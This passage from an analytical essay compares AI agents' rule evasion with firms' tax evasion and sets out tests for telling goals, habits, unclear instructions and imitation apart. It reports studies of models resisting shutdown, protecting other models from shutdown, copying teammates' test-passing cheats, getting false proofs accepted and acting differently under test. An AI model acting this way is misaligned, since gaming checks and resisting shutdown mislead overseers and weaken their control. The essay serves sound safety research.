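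A wish to finish the task fits the results better than a wish to survive, and Palisade's researchers had not claimed a survival motive. But finishing the task could itself be a robust objective, and a dangerous one if the model puts it ahead of an order to stop. A researcher could separate the two motives by shutting the model down after its last task, when only a model that sought to survive would still have a reason to resist.

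Persistence may also be a habit from training. Developers reward models for completed tasks, and a model that works around a missing file or a broken program completes more of them. The same behavior becomes a violation when the obstacle is a rule. Anthropic found violations by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue an independent goal. It also found that the models in the cybersecurity incidents never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises. These findings count against a hidden long-term plan, but they do not distinguish a habit of pushing past obstacles from a goal of completing whatever task the user sets, because both would produce the same conduct as long as the task is worth completing.

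Imitation can take a very general form. Some models act to prevent the shutdown of other models. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California suggested the models might be imitating human writing, since people often protect others they care about. The researchers also considered whether the models have a general aversion to harming other agents. These explanations are hard to separate because nobody can train a comparable model on human writing that contains no examples of loyalty.

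Vaid's experiments on agents that copy one another are more informative, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that a correct program would fail, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When a shared record contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of agents whose record contained only honest work.

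Vaid proposes that agents treat the label as permission. Adding one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent. Many agents cited the acceptance in their reasoning as the reason for copying. On this reading, the agents were unsure what the rule allowed, and the record misled them.

Permission cannot be the whole explanation, because 68 percent is still almost ten times the rate among agents working alone. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Agents could also copy a working method from the record if they hadn't thought of one themselves. When Vaid showed single agents cheating code without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. So the method had some effect by itself, but a much smaller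 one than a teammate's accepted cheat.

Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and others, working in a different setting, found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a ranking of models from one setting may not hold in another.

Cheating has also spread between agents outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to get false mathematical proofs accepted. The system automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false ones. It is hard to tell how much of the cheating in such cases was imitation. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*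 discusses an incident in which agents exchanged exploits on a message board, and argues that they would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. This objection has much less force against Vaid's experiments, because the agents in them could see a cheat without looking for one.

The explanations lead to different predictions. The predictions in the table are inferences from these studies and from the tests for goals and habits in animals.

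| Explanation | The developer clarifies the rule | The usual route closes | The outcome loses its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable goal | Evasion continues, perhaps less openly | The model looks for another route | Evasion stops |
| Unclear instruction | Evasion stops | The model may try another route it thinks the rule allows | Evasion stops |
| Trained habit | Evasion continues in familiar settings | The model stops or repeats the failed attempt | Evasion continues |
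| Imitation | Evasion falls if the clarification outweighs the example | Evasion stops unless another example is available | Evasion continues while the example is in view |

Several explanations can be true of the same model. An agent may have a habit of working around obstacles, read an unclear rule as permission, and take its method from a teammate.

### Which tests carry over

Clarifying the rule is the easiest test, since it may take only one sentence, but other information can contradict that sentence. Vaid had an honest agent post a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, and 82 percent cheated when the record showed the cheat as accepted. A researcher who tried only the second version might have concluded that the agents were determined to cheat, although they may have trusted the record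 more than a teammate's message. Conversely, good behavior after an unusually explicit warning is weak evidence of how a model will behave when users write ordinary, careless instructions.

To test for a robust objective, a researcher has to block the model's usual method and see whether it finds another. In the coding example, the company could lock the test files and check whether the agent repairs the program, reports the problem or gets a passing score some other way. A switch to another forbidden method would resemble firms' switch from accounting manipulation to overproduction. The researcher should know beforehand that another method exists and that the model has the skill to find it.

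Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way to account for skill. They measured how well models performed the separate parts of a task, used this to predict how well each model could do the whole task, and compared the prediction with its actual performance. Most models did not fully use their abilities, and encouragement in the instructions made only a moderate difference.

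The same comparison could work for evasion. Suppose that after the company locks the files, the agent finds another way around the rule in 20 percent of tasks. If it finds a workaround in only 25 percent of tasks when the researcher openly asks for one, it is using most of its ability. If it finds one in 90 percent of tasks when asked, it is leaving most opportunities unused, and it probably doesn't have a strong objective of passing the tests by any means. Everitt and colleagues studied goals that they gave to the models, so applying the method to a goal nobody assigned goes beyond what they tested. The agent might also hold back when asked, which would make its ability look smaller than it is.

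For AI systems, the equivalent of changing a tax rate is changing how much a model loses by evading. *Propensity Inference* (2026), an AISI study, changes 12 features of a model's surroundings, six of them strategic and six not, and measures how each affects unsanctioned behavior. Models at all capability levels responded to instructions to pursue their goals, to avoid misaligned action or to act independently. More capable models responded more strongly to conflicts between goals. We would expect this if they weigh such conflicts more carefully, but they may just understand the descriptions better.

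*Propensity Inference* reports relative effects (odds ratios) instead of absolute rates, much as economists report elasticities. Doubling the odds of a violation raises a rate of 1 percent to almost 2 percent, and a rate of 50 percent to 67 percent. Odds ratios let researchers compare settings where violations are rare with settings where they are common, but someone deciding whether to use a model also needs to know which of those settings is closer to real use.

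The researcher also needs a record that the model had no reason to falsify, as the Iranian economists had when they compared income tax returns with value-added tax returns. For a coding agent, that could be an automatic log of the files it changed. Google's measurement worked because it compared the solutions with the reasoning. Anthropic's guidance on judging transcripts uses written reasoning cautiously, because it may not reflect what caused the behavior. The guidance combines that reasoning with evidence about what else the model could have done and how its behavior changed in similar runs.

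A model's internal activity can be another such record. Vaid trained a detector to recognize the internal state of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, when its instructions permit cheating. On a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent with explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This difference only weakly supports the idea that the label works as permission, because the scores' uncertainty ranges overlap.

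A second record stays independent only while nobody trains the model on it. If Google had added a penalty for the signs of hacking in the solutions, training might have removed the hacking or only the signs that the detector recognized.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A researcher with access to an AI model can copy it, change one sentence in its input and run it a thousand times. This makes many of the problems that have occupied public finance for four decades, such as finding a fair comparison group, much easier. An economist can't observe the same furniture maker in the same October under a different tax rate. Coles and colleagues had to find other companies with slightly different past losses, and the French researchers could not observe a firm of 49 employees in a France without the threshold.

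Repeated runs also show how much a model's behavior varies. If AISI's 43 runs were independent, nine violations are consistent with an underlying rate of about 11 to 35 percent. A single transcript can't show whether a model does the same thing in one run out of five or one in a million. But a rerun is also a test, so a model that recognizes tests may behave differently in every rerun than it would in real use, whereas the furniture maker's tax return records something the firm actually did.

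Firms also operate within more institutions than AI systems do. Auditors check a listed company's accounts, the law identifies its owners and directors, and tax agencies can demand invoices from its customers. Even with these institutions, it was hard to say whether an objective belonged to the company, its chief executive or its tax adviser. A model's conduct may depend on its developer's training, a customer's standing instructions, a user's request and what other agents have written in a shared file.

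In Vaid's experiments, a tendency to cheat apparently built up within a conversation and mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with an empty record, and 70 percent of them cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the rate for agents with no such history. A developer that searched the model itself for a lasting goal of cheating might therefore find nothing, even though the agents cheated persistently while the conversation lasted.

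Economists can measure a firm's choices in money, but researchers have no comparable unit for a model's choices. An economist can notice if a firm pays 40 cents to save 30 cents in tax, but nobody knows how much a model "should" give up to finish a task. A researcher can find that warnings or higher stakes reduce evasion, but can't express the result in a common unit and compare it with what a purely self-interested system would give up.

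An AI system's evasion rate, like a tax elasticity, depends partly on the rules. In one of Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Among single agents whose instructions also said that work passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. Two companies could therefore test the same model on the same problems with different instructions and report evasion rates of 6 percent and 44 percent.
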